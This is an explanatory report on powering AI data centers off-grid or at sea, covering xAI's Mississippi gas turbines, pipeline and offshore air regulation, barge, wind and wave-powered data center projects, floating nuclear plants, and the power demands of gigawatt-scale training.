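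Neither ruling shut down a turbine. Brown had not decided on the shutdown request by the end of October, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 69 temporary turbines in Southaven. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that the company plans to remove them by July 2027 as it moves to a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. If the first turbines stay until then, they will have been there almost two years, which is just within the EPA's limit for temporary turbines but far beyond Mississippi's.

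### How much control the permit gives

Formally, a state agency must approve a large gas plant before anyone builds it. But after Memphis residents resisted, xAI moved its generation across the state line, and the neighboring state's agency waived the permit within four days. Citizen suits are a check on such leniency. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026) notes that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private parties can enforce the Clean Air Act even after a state has signed off, but that depends on the appeals.

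The suit is also slow, and the Southaven turbines have been running for more than a year. The penalties may be too small to matter to xAI. One violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, and the company is building a $20 billion data center in Mississippi.

Air permits disclose more, because an application gives the location, number and type of the turbines. Anyone can use these details to estimate the site's power, often before construction. The exemption in Southaven meant there was no such public file, so the NAACP had to piece together the plant's growth from state emails, satellite photographs and a thermal image that showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running on October 31, 2025.

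As with a building permit, the agency doesn't learn what the chips compute and couldn't refuse a permit because of it, since the statute regulates air pollution. In the xAI case, the federal government did cite the model's purpose, but as a reason to let the turbines run.

### The pipeline

The 100-megawatt plant in the example burns about 23 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a one-gigawatt plant would burn ten times as much. Hardly any site could store more than a few hours' supply. If the pipeline company shuts off the gas, a data center with no grid connection loses power unless its turbines can switch to diesel and it has enough diesel stored.

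FERC approves interstate gas pipelines and regulates their rates. States oversee the pipelines that stay within their borders, and in Texas the Railroad Commission does this. FERC has no authority over the gathering lines that collect gas from wells, so a data center beside a West Texas gas field may avoid FERC oversight of both its fuel and its electricity.

Cutting off a data center's gas would shut it down nearly as effectively as opening the utility's breaker, but the law makes this hard to use for controlling AI. The Natural Gas Act forbids interstate pipelines to discriminate unduly among customers, and they generally need FERC's approval to abandon a service. FERC approves new pipelines under a test of "public convenience and necessity", but the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) that such language doesn't let the regulator pursue the general welfare.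 FERC's predecessor couldn't use it to ban job discrimination at the companies it regulated. The risks of an AI model seem at least as unrelated to the price and supply of gas as job discrimination is.

### Turbines at sea

A turbine on a ship can run without a pipeline if tankers bring it liquefied gas. The air rules that apply depend on where the ship is. Within state waters, which usually extend three nautical miles from the coast, the state's permit program applies much as it does on land.

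Farther offshore, the Clean Air Act covers "outer continental shelf sources". The EPA regulates most of them, and within 25 miles of a state's boundary it applies the same requirements as on the neighboring shore. The Interior Department regulates those in the central and western Gulf and off Alaska's North Slope. Congress wrote these rules for offshore energy facilities such as drilling rigs. Under EPA regulations, a vessel counts as a source only when it is attached to the seabed to explore for or produce resources, or attached to another regulated facility. A moored barge that burns imported gas to power chips meets neither condition, so it could well fall outside the rules.

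The remaining limits come from MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. Its NOx limits apply to piston engines above 130 kilowatts, and regulators don't generally apply them to gas turbines. Its sulfur limits apply to fuel, and liquefied natural gas meets them because it contains almost no sulfur. Even if the NOx limits did apply, turbines that make a plant a major source in Mississippi would easily meet them on a ship. The strictest limit, for fast engines on newer ships in specially protected waters, is about 2 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the 100-megawatt plant in the example emits about 0.4 grams without any catalyst.

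## Data centers on barges, wind platforms and wave-powered vessels

Only one sizable data center seems to be running at sea. It lies on the seabed near Shanghai and gets most of its power from offshore wind. The other projects developers have proposed, including every design meant to work far from a coast, are small prototypes or drawings.

### Moored barges

A barge at a jetty is the most conventional of these designs. Seatrium's 30-megawatt barge has no propulsion engine, and each of its six modules contains servers, cooling and power distribution. The barge would generate its own electricity, though Offshore doesn't name the fuel, and use seawater for cooling. Bureau Veritas, a classification society (a private body that writes technical rules for ships and checks that they comply), has given the design approval in principle, which generally means it has reviewed the concept and found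 nothing to rule it out. A shipyard would still need approval for the detailed drawings and an inspection of the finished barge.

Other shipbuilders are considering larger projects. Samsung Heavy Industries of South Korea is working on a floating data center with the Mousterian Corporation. Current offshore projects range from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts, according to *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026).

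Atomarine puts the computing and the power supply on separate hulls, so the operator could later replace the gas-fired power vessel with a nuclear one without touching the servers. Atomarine advertises 1.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year and a campus of six barges. But the pictures on its site are renderings, and the company only joined Y Combinator, a program for young startups, in summer 2026.

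Atomarine bases its gas vessel on the ships that carry liquefied natural gas. A large one holds about 174,000 cubic meters of liquid, which becomes roughly 3.7 billion cubic feet of gas. The 100-megawatt plant in the previous section would take about five months to burn that much, and a 450-megawatt campus about five weeks. A power vessel would need some of the space for turbines, so its fuel would run out sooner. Even so, the chips might keep running for weeks after a government stopped the deliveries, whereas a land site that loses its pipeline usually has only hours of power left.

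### Wind platforms and the Shanghai seabed

Aikido Technologies, a San Francisco company, wants to put servers inside the legs of a floating wind platform. New Atlas' *Ambitious startup plans to put AI data centers in offshore wind turbines* describes three legs, each ending in a ballast tank that reaches about 20 meters below the surface. Each tank would hold mostly fresh water, with a sealed 3-to-4-megawatt data hall at the top. The servers' heat would pass through the steel walls into the sea. One platform would carry 10 to 12 megawatts of computing under a 15-to-18-megawatt turbine.

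The turbine's full output would be enough to power the platform, but it reaches that output only in strong wind. Good offshore turbines average around half their rated output over a year, which would be 7.5 to 9 megawatts here. At Aikido's PUE of 1.08, the platform would need about 11 to 13 megawatts to keep all its servers busy. Batteries could carry it through a calm night, but they can't make up a shortfall of around 30% over a year. Aikido plans to keep a grid connection as a backup, and on these numbers the platform would use it heavily. The platform would therefore have behind-the-meter generation but wouldn't be off-grid.

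Aikido has so far floated a quarter-scale platform with no working equipment on it. It planned to add a refurbished wind turbine and a 100-kilowatt data center, then launch the platform off Norway by the end of 2026. That was still a plan in March, and the launch is unconfirmed. Aikido has identified a site for its first commercial project, in the UK, and hopes to start operating there in 2028.

The data center near Shanghai is much further along. Its developer, HiCloud, has had about 24 megawatts in full operation since May 2026, according to Sacra's *AI Compute Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy*. HiCloud has said that offshore wind supplies more than 95% of the electricity. The rest most likely comes from the shore grid, since customers need service even when the wind is weak, but a yearly percentage doesn't show how much the site depends on the grid on a calm day.

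### How Panthalassa's vessel works

Panthalassa's vessel works like a hydroelectric dam whose reservoir is refilled by waves. A tug tows the vessel out lying flat. It then turns upright, with a bulb at the surface and a tube hanging tens of meters below, open to the sea at the bottom. When a wave lifts or drops the hull, inertia makes the water in the tube lag behind. That water acts as a piston and forces water up into a pressurized reservoir in the bulb. The water then drains through a turbine, which spins a generator, and returns to the tube.

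The same bobbing makes a cutout near the bottom of the hull push water backward, which drives the vessel forward. In Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas*, Sheldon-Coulson compares the vessel to a robot vacuum cleaner that never stops moving. The operator steers the vessel in circles to keep it in a region. Most versions would carry a battery that could run the computers for two to four hours. The chips sit in a sealed, nitrogen-filled enclosure and release heat into the cold water outside.

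The output depends heavily on the size of the waves. In deep water, the power passing through each meter of a wave's width is roughly:

power (kilowatts per meter) ≈ 0.5 × height² × period

Height is in meters, and the period is the number of seconds between crests. Sheldon-Coulson says waves average 4 to 4.5 meters in the parts of the Southern Hemisphere where he wants to operate. Waves that size with a 12-second period would carry about 1,600 kilowatts to a hull 15 meters wide. His own figure is higher, at 2,500 kilowatts, partly because power depends on the square of wave height, which gives storms more weight in the average.

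Ocean-3 is about 7.6 meters wide and will start in the gentler North Pacific. In 2.5-meter waves with a 10-second period, fairly typical off Oregon, about 240 kilowatts would reach it, so its 30-kilowatt output would be about an eighth of that. A 15-meter vessel that captured the same share in southern waters would generate about 200 to 310 kilowatts. Wave machines don't scale this neatly, but the estimate makes the 200 kilowatts planned for Ocean-4 look reasonable.

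Press figures near a megawatt for Ocean-2, the 2024 prototype, probably describe the range of possible designs and not what the vessel produced. Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that a vessel could be designed for anything from 200 kilowatts to a megawatt, and that about 400 kilowatts would probably be the most economical. An earlier Latitude Media article gave only the top of that range. Ocean-2 was about nine meters across at the top, not much wider than Ocean-3. Its three-week trial was in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, between Washington and Vancouver Island, as Brown reported at the time in *That mysterious floating object near Everett*. Neither that article nor PRIMRE's *Ocean-2*, an entry in a US Department of Energy database, gives the vessel's output.

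The accounts also differ on whether the early prototypes did any computing. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times says they tested computing, while Latitude Media says Ocean-1 and Ocean-2 had no data center parts. The computing may have been on Wavehopper, another 2024 prototype that Sheldon-Coulson mentions. He says Ocean-3 will be the first to run AI inference at sea.

He had expected the first Ocean-3 vessel to enter the water in October 2026, but in early December it was still in Everett for final checks. Two more should follow by the summer of 2027. The Journal also gives 2027 for Ocean-4, though Sheldon-Coulson gives early 2028 for the larger vessels meant for southern waters. In November, Panthalassa opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where about 50 people will eventually roll steel plate and use robots to weld it into hulls, according to KNKX's *Vancouver gets a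 factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026).

### Mocean and smaller projects

Mocean's machine has a floating body that moves with the swell and drives a generator directly. In its sea trial, it survived waves of up to 40 feet but generated only about 10 kilowatts, and less in small waves, according to TechSpot. Mocean wants 500 kilowatts from each unit. Solar panels would supply some of that, and batteries would cover calm, overcast days.

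Mocean's timetable is also ambitious. Cameron McNatt is aiming for a gigawatt within five years, yet the company expects only early commercial deployments from 2030 onward. A gigawatt would take 2,000 units of 500 kilowatts each, and Mocean would have a year or two to install nearly all of them.

Ocean Power Technologies, a New Jersey company, makes prototype buoys that run mainly on waves, wind and sun. In October it signed a nonbinding letter of intent with Stratum Holdings to explore whether the buoys could power AI equipment.

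### What a satellite link can carry

Engineers could connect a barge at a jetty to ordinary optical fiber. Panthalassa's vessels and Mocean's units would rely on satellites. Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres* gives a data rate of one to two gigabits per second for each Panthalassa vessel but cites no source.

That is plenty for answering requests, since chips writing 10,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second would produce about a third of a megabit per second of plain text. Sheldon-Coulson says the satellite adds about a tenth of a second of delay, which hardly matters to someone waiting minutes for a program to write code.

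Sending the model itself takes much longer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8,000 gigabits. If the link is as fast toward the vessel as away from it, a new copy would take between one and a little over two hours to arrive. That delay is acceptable for an operator who updates the model every few months. It is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, because the developer keeps adjusting the model and the vessels need fresh copies to keep producing useful attempts. Sheldon-Coulson lists reinforcement learning as one of his fleet's two main uses, so he may need smaller models, compressed updates or a training method that works with outdated copies.

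Construction Digital also wrote that the link suits the training of large models. Sheldon-Coulson says the opposite about conventional training, which he thinks needs about 100 megawatts of tightly connected chips in one place. Vessels near each other could exchange data by radio, but he doesn't consider that a major part of the business.

### Corrosion, marine growth and repairs

Salt water corrodes steel, and barnacles and mussels settle on almost anything left in the sea. Their growth adds weight and roughness, a particular problem for a vessel that depends on the exact shape of its hull. It can also insulate the steel that carries heat away from the servers. Panthalassa says its coatings should last at least 15 years. Sheldon-Coulson adds that the water in the turbine mostly recirculates, so it brings in few nutrients to support growth, but this doesn't protect the outside of the hull.

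Servers that need regular attention are harder to keep running at sea than on land. In *Floating Data Centers*, Genco argues that operators will have to stock spare parts, train crews and design racks that are easy to reach, because every hour spent waiting for a part or a specialist is lost computing. He is a vice president of ABS, an American classification society that works with developers of floating data centers, so he has reason to be optimistic about them, but even he thinks reliability will be harder to achieve than flotation.

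He gives the industry's standard uptime guarantee as 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Panthalassa's simulations, which use 11 years of weather data, show full power 99 to 99.8% of the time. The computers would be short of power for 18 to 88 hours a year, though they would usually slow down rather than stop. Server failures might cause a further loss of about 1% compared with a site on land. A customer running long jobs could probably accept this if the price were low enough.

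A Panthalassa vessel will have nobody aboard to replace a failed server, so the company would order the vessel home, which takes a week or two, and exchange the whole sealed enclosure. If the power electronics failed completely, the vessel might be unable to generate power, and a ship would have to fetch it. Sheldon-Coulson expects that to happen to about one vessel in a thousand. But his prototypes have operated at sea only for weeks at a time, so the long service lives are still design goals.

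Microsoft's seabed experiment off Orkney gives him some support. Fewer of its nearly 900 submerged servers broke than in a comparison group on land, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*. Cold water, nitrogen and the absence of dust and people may all have helped. However, those servers lay still, whereas Panthalassa's would ride waves taller than a person for years. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and Sacra concludes that it proved the technology but didn't produce a repeatable business.

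Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy institute at the University of Victoria, has little doubt that a structure can survive at sea, since people have built ships for the worst ocean conditions. Latitude Media suggests that cost is the more pressing problem, because other wave energy companies have failed to make their machines cheaply enough. Panthalassa estimates that a full-scale vessel costs $1 million to $1.5 million to manufacture, before logistics and maintenance. The chips cost far more, and Sheldon-Coulson says the vessel can be as little as a tenth of the total cost. If he is right, an operator can afford a good deal of extra steel to keep the chips running, but also loses a lot of money whenever a vessel is out of service.

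### Which projects stay tied to a coast

| Project | Status in early December 2026 | Location and link to shore |
|---|---|---|
| HiCloud, about 24 MW | Operating | Seabed near Shanghai, with cables |
| Seatrium, 30 MW | Approval in principle | At a jetty |
| Atomarine, 75–100 MW per barge | Renderings | Coastal waters, with a data link to shore |
| Aikido, 10–12 MW | Test unit unconfirmed | Offshore wind sites, with grid backup |
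| Mocean, 500 kW per unit | 10 kW trial finished | Moored offshore, satellite only |
| Panthalassa, 30 kW | Awaiting launch | Open ocean, satellite only |

A government keeps most of its ordinary oversight of a project in its ports or close to its coast. It can require permission for the mooring, send inspectors aboard and, where there is a cable, have someone on land disconnect it. A grid cable also makes the data center a utility customer. DeepGreen's tidal sites, which need federal permits even for preliminary studies, would be in a similar position. Mocean's units have no cable, but a country hosting them in its waters could still set conditions for the site.

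Panthalassa's vessels would operate away from the coast and without a cable to shore, but they would still need some contact with land. They are built in a factory and have to come back whenever the owner wants newer chips, which in this industry means every few years. The factory is currently on the Columbia River, where American inspectors can easily reach it. Sheldon-Coulson would prefer to build later factories near the southern waters where the vessels will work.

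## Floating nuclear plants, from Akademik Lomonosov to export barges

A full-size Panthalassa vessel would generate a few hundred kilowatts. The Akademik Lomonosov, a Russian barge with two nuclear reactors, can generate 70 megawatts regardless of wind and waves. It has supplied the Arctic port of Pevek since December 2019 and is still the world's only operating floating nuclear power plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Floating nuclear power plant 'has boosted air quality'* (2026).

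### From the core to the shore cable

In a reactor's core, uranium atoms split and release heat. Russia's floating reactors carry this heat away with water, kept under enough pressure to stay liquid at around 300°C. The water picks up radioactivity, so it circulates in a closed loop and heats a second loop, where separate water boils. The steam spins a turbine and generator, and seawater cools the steam back into liquid. Cables carry the electricity to a substation on shore. At best, about a third of the heat becomes electricity. Most of the rest goes into the sea, though the town of Pevek uses some to heat homes.

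*Facilitating Global Deployment of Floating Nuclear Power Plants* (Izmaylov, 2025) defines a floating plant as a vessel without its own propulsion that carries a reactor and depends on equipment and buildings on shore. Tugs tow it into place, because an engine would add cost and take up room on a vessel that may spend ten years at the same quay.

An owner who builds the plant in a shipyard avoids most of the digging and concrete work of a land site and can tow the plant away for major repairs. Izmaylov expects shipyard construction to make reactors faster and cheaper to build. The World Nuclear Association, which published his report, represents the nuclear industry. Several employees of Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns the Akademik Lomonosov, contributed to the report.

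### Two American projects

The US Army operated the first floating nuclear plant. In the 1960s it removed the engine from the Sturgis, a Second World War cargo ship, and installed a 10-megawatt reactor. The Sturgis supplied power to the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1976, and the Army removed the reactor's fuel in 1977.

The next American project was far larger. Offshore Power Systems, a joint venture of the reactor maker Westinghouse and the shipbuilder Tenneco, planned to build 1,150-megawatt plants at a factory in Jacksonville, Florida. In 1972 a New Jersey utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, ordered two for a site about three miles off the coast near Atlantic City, where a breakwater would protect them from waves and ships. It later ordered two more. Local opponents fought the plan. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than the utility had forecast,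 and it canceled all four orders in 1978. American regulators licensed Offshore Power Systems to manufacture eight plants in 1982, but the company had no customers by then and never built one.

### Akademik Lomonosov

Construction of the Akademik Lomonosov began in 2007 at a yard in Severodvinsk and moved to the Baltic Shipyard in St. Petersburg the next year, according to NTI's *Akademik Lomonosov*. The barge was originally due to be finished in 2010.

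Rosatom planned to fuel the reactors in St. Petersburg and then tow the barge past Scandinavia. After local protests and pressure from Norway, it towed the barge unfueled to Murmansk in 2018 and loaded the fuel there, as Antena 3's *Rusia construiește un „Cernobîl plutitor” la șantierul naval din Sankt Petersburg* reports. The barge left for Pevek in August 2019, connected to the local grid that December and began commercial operation in May 2020.

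A widely repeated 2015 estimate put the cost of the Akademik Lomonosov at about 37 billion rubles, then roughly $740 million. That is more than $10,000 per kilowatt, several times the price of a gas plant.

Izmaylov reports that the plant supplied 978 million kilowatt-hours in its first five years, to the end of 2024. Its average output was therefore:

978 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ 22,300 kilowatts

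That is about 22 megawatts, or a third of its capacity. Large nuclear plants on land commonly average 80 to 90% of theirs. The Vietnamese news site Soha later reported a total of more than 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours in *Nga chế tạo "kỳ quan công nghệ"*, which implies a similar average up to May 2026.

Low demand probably explains much of this. Pevek has only 4,000 to 5,000 people, and the plant's other customers are mainly mines. Heating the town also reduces the electricity the plant can deliver. Rosatom says it can send about 76 megawatts to shore when nobody is using its heat, but only about 44 when heat demand is highest. A data center would need nearly full power at all hours, and the Akademik Lomonosov has never supplied a customer with that kind of demand. The barge is more novel than its reactors, which derive from a long series of icebreaker reactors.

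The plant also needs a good deal of equipment on land. Pevek's grid is not connected to the rest of Russia's. In 2023, a new 490-kilometer power line linked the town to Bilibino, where an old nuclear plant has since shut down. The barge now supplies more of the region's power, so an outage would matter more than it would have in 2020.

### Refueling and the base in Murmansk

Most land reactors replace part of their fuel every 12 to 18 months. On the Akademik Lomonosov, the crew replaces all 121 fuel assemblies in a reactor at once, and each reactor can run for up to three and a half years between refuelings, according to World Nuclear News' *First refuelling at floating nuclear power plant*. The crew refueled one reactor in 2023 and the other in 2024. In August 2026 it refueled the first one again and planned to reconnect it to the grid in early October, according to RusCable's *На ПАТЭС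 завершилась плановая перегрузка ядерного топлива одного из реакторов* (2026). The second reactor is due for refueling in 2027.

*New batch of uranium fuel shipped along Russia's Northern Sea Route* (Nilsen, 2026) describes the fuel supply chain. A factory near Moscow makes the fuel and sends it by rail to a northern port, and a ship takes it to Pevek during the Arctic shipping season. The crew stores spent fuel on board, first in water for several years and then in dry storage. The spent fuel must eventually go back to Murmansk by sea and then by rail to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals.

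The barge is due to return to Murmansk every 12 years for an overhaul. No yard along the Northern Sea Route can take a vessel that size, so Rosatom wants to start building a €700 million yard near Murmansk in 2027, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Rosatom to begin construction of €700 million shipyard in Murmansk in 2027*. Rosatom is also having a new ship built to handle nuclear fuel because the one that serves its icebreakers is more than 40 years old.

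Tugs could move the barge to many other ports, but it would still need this base for refueling, waste handling and overhauls. A foreign buyer would have to rely on Rosatom for these services or build its own base. Relying on Rosatom would give the company leverage over the buyer, though that leverage would take effect slowly.

### Four barges for a copper mine

Rosatom has four more floating plants on order, all for the Baimskaya copper and gold mine, about 400 kilometers inland from Pevek. The mine needs around 300 megawatts. Three barges would supply it, and the fourth would replace any that was away for refueling or maintenance, according to World Nuclear News' *Second reactor manufactured for floating nuclear plant* (2026).

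Each barge will have two RITM-200S reactors, a version of the reactors on Russia's newest icebreakers. World Nuclear News gives 58 megawatts of electricity per reactor, while Decouple's *Arctic Baseload* gives 53. Two reactors at 53 megawatts match the 106 in the barge's model name, FPU-106, so the larger number may include power that the plant uses itself. The RITM-200S core will hold four times as much energy as the Akademik Lomonosov's and need refueling about every five years, according to World Nuclear News' *Development of nuclear fuel 'complete' for RITM-200S floating power project*.

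Russian shipyards were too busy to build the hulls in time, so Rosatom ordered them from the Chinese company Wison. The first hull reached St. Petersburg in March 2026. The factory had finished both reactors for it by September, and the Baltic Shipyard was fitting out the barge in October. The other three hulls were still under construction in China.

Under the original contract, the first two plants were due on site in early 2027, the third in early 2028 and the fourth in early 2031. Antena 3, citing the Barents Observer, reports that early 2027 is doubtful but that the first barge could still arrive late that year. MarineLink's *Floating Nuclear* gives 2028 as the expected start of its operation. Rosatom hasn't said where it will load the fuel. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear adviser at the environmental group Bellona, thinks it will probably do so in St. Petersburg, as it did with the recent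 icebreakers. Tugs would then tow fueled reactors past Scandinavia, which Norway prevented last time.

Sanctions strengthened the case for powering the Baimskaya mine with reactors. The mine has no grid or gas pipeline within reach, and Decouple argues that Russia couldn't count on getting large gas turbines because it had relied on Western manufacturers for them. Russia could make the reactors and their fuel itself. A floating reactor can therefore let a sanctioned state generate power without equipment that other countries could withhold.

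### Rosatom's export version

Rosatom offers foreign customers a barge of at least 100 megawatts, with RITM-200M reactors and a service life of up to 60 years. According to Soha, the reactors run ten years between refuelings. That is about three times as long as at Pevek, so cutting off their fuel supply could take most of a decade to shut them down.

Alexei Likhachev, who runs Rosatom, predicts "dozens of floating power units" in World Nuclear News' *Rosatom considers Murmansk site focused on floating power plant construction* (2026). In April 2026 he said talks with Indonesia had entered their final phase. Rosatom is also talking to Brazil, Argentina, Malaysia and Cuba, but by late October it had no foreign contract for a floating plant.

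### Designs outside Russia

MarineLink counts 118 designs and prototypes for floating reactors around the world. Very few have been submitted to a regulator or classification society, and outside Russia there seem to be no firm orders for a commercial plant.

South Korea's floating reactor project is among the more advanced. In December 2025, ABS, the American classification society, gave approval in principle to a Samsung Heavy Industries platform with two SMART100 reactors, according to *Samsung's U.S. Partnership Targets A Floating Advanced Reactor* in Tomorrow's World Today. South Korea's nuclear regulator had approved the land version of the reactor in 2024. Samsung has since signed a memorandum of understanding with Sargent & Lundy, an American engineering firm, to develop a platform that could take several types of reactor. Neither company has ordered a plant under the memorandum.

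The Danish company Saltfoss has sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a letter of intent about its seaMSR-100 reactor and a 600-megawatt barge (Tripathi, 2026, *600 MW floating nuclear power barge targets US*). Samsung would build the hulls in South Korea, and workers in the United States would assemble the reactors. Saltfoss is asking for early talks with the regulator. The letter isn't a license application and doesn't commit a customer to buy.

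China General Nuclear announced in 2016 that it had started building a 60-megawatt floating plant, the ACPR50S, and hoped to finish it by 2020. The plant still isn't operating, and its status is unclear.

Newcleo, a developer of lead-cooled reactors, is at an earlier stage. According to *200-MWe marine microreactors could power ports, desalination and electro-fuel plants* (Gosavi, 2026), it leads an 18-month study of a barge with several 200-megawatt reactors, has nearly €1 million from a French program for the work, and has a target date of 2036.

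### Pairing a reactor with a data center

Several companies want to sell floating nuclear power to data centers, but none appears to have signed a supply contract in 2026. Atomarine's reactor vessel is still a plan. In February, a consortium led by the British company Core Power proposed a 300-megawatt floating plant to the Pentagon. The plant would sit at a naval dock and could power a data center directly, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Consortium Proposes Floating Nuclear Plant for U.S. Military* (2026). The Pentagon's response is unclear.

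Bluecore Energy, founded in California in January 2026, is working with the Port of Long Beach on barges with 10-megawatt reactors for ports and data centers. Its founder, Kofi Asante, says the barges could sit miles from shore and send power through a subsea cable (Blum, 2026, *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers*). The port's chief executive says the idea is years away. California has also banned new nuclear plants since 1976, though its lawmakers are debating whether to study lifting the ban.

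The most detailed public design comes from ABS and the naval architects Herbert Engineering. ABS's *Floating Nuclear Power Data Center*, published in June 2025, describes a barge 172 meters long and 50 meters wide, with two reactors at each end and three levels of servers in the middle. Each reactor would produce 50 megawatts of heat, and together the four would generate up to 70 megawatts of electricity. The servers and their cooling would use 60 megawatts, leaving the rest for peaks and other equipment.

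At the design's PUE of 1.15, about 52 of the 60 megawatts would reach the servers. That could run about 41,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips in the server model that ABS considered. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 kilowatts per chip for the newer GB200 generation, the full 60 megawatts would support about 22,000 chips.

Nearly all the energy becomes heat, so the barge would have to get rid of as much as 200 megawatts. ABS mentions a 2°C limit on warming for some inland and coastal waters, and to stay within it the barge would need about 25 tonnes of water a second. ABS therefore wants a site with a strong enough current, such as a large river estuary.

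Without a shore connection, the reactors would also have to match the servers' demand. ABS says modern small reactors can change their output by up to 10% of full power per minute. That is fast enough for a gradual fall in use after midnight, but the load from a large training run can rise and fall within seconds. ABS suggests adding batteries, which would probably be essential for training, and scheduling computing to match the reactors' output.

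ABS describes the reactor technology as immature and leaves the barge's environmental effects and security to later studies. It assumes the barge will sit at a pier, with fiber, backup power and a crew that lives on land. ABS says putting it offshore would be "significantly challenging" because of the cost of a subsea data cable, the delay of satellite links and the difficulty of getting people aboard. ABS would consider an offshore site for a larger version of about 200 megawatts, which would need more cooling water. That version would have a permanent crew, a fiber cable to land and possibly a helipad.

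## Whether power at sea can reach the gigawatt scale of AI training

Even the larger barge that ABS would consider, at about 200 megawatts, would have less than a fifth of the power of the biggest AI site on land. In its November 2026 ranking, Epoch AI puts New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

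One training run doesn't necessarily use all of a site's power. The largest runs used about 100 to 150 megawatts each in 2025, according to S&P Global, which cites *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI. *Scaling Intelligence* projects that the largest runs will need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI cautions that it didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power.

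### One gigawatt of computing

Atomarine models a PUE of 1.1 for its platforms. At that PUE, a site at sea with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment needs 1.1 gigawatts of firm power, meaning power available at all hours.

| Design | Units for 1 GW of computing | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov | 16 | 70 MW each, always at full output |
| Power barge of 100 MW | 11 | Always at full output |
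| Seatrium data center barge | 34 | 30 MW of computing each |
| Aikido wind platform | About 90 | 10–12 MW of computing each, before allowing for calm weather |
| Wave-powered vessel of 200 kW | 5,500 | Always at full output |

The nuclear counts are too low because reactors stop for refueling and repairs. The Baimskaya mine ordered one spare barge for every three it needs. At that ratio, a site with eleven 100-megawatt nuclear barges would need about four spares. The counts for wind and waves depend on the weather.

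### Calm weather and gas deliveries

Since even good offshore turbines average only about half their maximum output, the site needs 2.2 gigawatts of turbines to average 1.1. The 90 Aikido platforms would together carry only 1.35 to 1.6 gigawatts, so the developer would have to add roughly 30 to 60 turbines with no servers underneath.

That gives the site enough electricity over a year, but not on every day of it. To get through three days without wind, it would need to store:

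1.1 gigawatts × 72 hours ≈ 79 gigawatt-hours

The largest battery plants on land store a few gigawatt-hours each. A 20-foot battery container holds about 5 megawatt-hours, so the site would need about 16,000 of them. A solar project near Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025 to supply a steady gigawatt, is to include a 19-gigawatt-hour battery, but that battery mainly has to supply power overnight.

If the site relied on grid backup, as Aikido plans to, the grid would have to keep about 1.1 gigawatts ready for calm days, and the developer would again have to wait in the interconnection queue. The operator could instead switch off the chips, but they are the most expensive part of the site.

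Waves are steadier than wind because swell from distant storms keeps arriving after the local wind drops. If Panthalassa's simulations are right, its vessels would need only the few hours of battery storage that most versions of the design already include.

Gas turbines give firm power for as long as the fuel lasts. The 174,000 cubic meters in a large liquefied natural gas carrier contain about 1,090 gigawatt-hours of heat. In a combined-cycle plant that turns half of this into electricity, one cargo would last:

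1,090 gigawatt-hours × 0.5 ÷ 1.1 gigawatts ≈ 495 hours, or about 20 days

The site would need about 18 cargoes a year. A cargo would last about two weeks with the simple-cycle turbines that developers can get fastest. Either way, a ship nearly 300 meters long would have to keep returning to the same spot, where anyone watching could see it. If the supplier stopped selling, the site would have three weeks of power at most, unless it kept a second full carrier alongside.

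### Power swings on an isolated supply

A generator's speed sets the frequency of the electricity it produces. If the chips suddenly draw less power, the generator speeds up until its governor reduces its fuel. On a large grid, thousands of generators share the disturbance, but an isolated site's own generators must absorb all of it.

Training is hard to power because the chips all pause at almost the same moment to exchange results. During the pause, an Nvidia H100 chip's power draw falls by 80% almost at once, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The swing is smaller when averaged over a whole site. Genco puts it at 30 to 60% within milliseconds, which would be 300 to 600 megawatts at the gigawatt site.

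These power swings also occur on large grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the utility Dominion, which recorded a load rising and falling about every two and a half seconds. At first, people mistook it for a grid stability fault. Another utility, Southern Company, now limits a data center's swings to 10 megawatts if they repeat between 0.1 and 5 times a second, measured in narrow frequency bands, and to 2.5 megawatts if they are faster. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that regular swings can also set off resonance in rotating machinery.

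In *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated an isolated 2.5-megawatt-class diesel generator supplying a data center. They tested eight versions of the generator to find the largest change in load each could take while keeping the frequency between 59.4 and 60.6 hertz and preventing it from changing too fast. For a single sudden change, the limit ranged from 192 to 381 kilowatts, or about 8 to 15% of the generator's rating. When the computing paused and then resumed, the limit fell to between 135 and 282 kilowatts, because the second change could arrive while the governor was still responding to the first.

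Turbines and reactors behave differently from a diesel engine, so the percentages won't apply to them exactly. If they did, the gigawatt site could tolerate a sudden change of about 85 to 170 megawatts, well short of the 300 to 600 that training might produce. Inference can also make the frequency unstable. In one simulated mix of inference and diffusion (a method for generating images), it moved in and out of the safe range within minutes.

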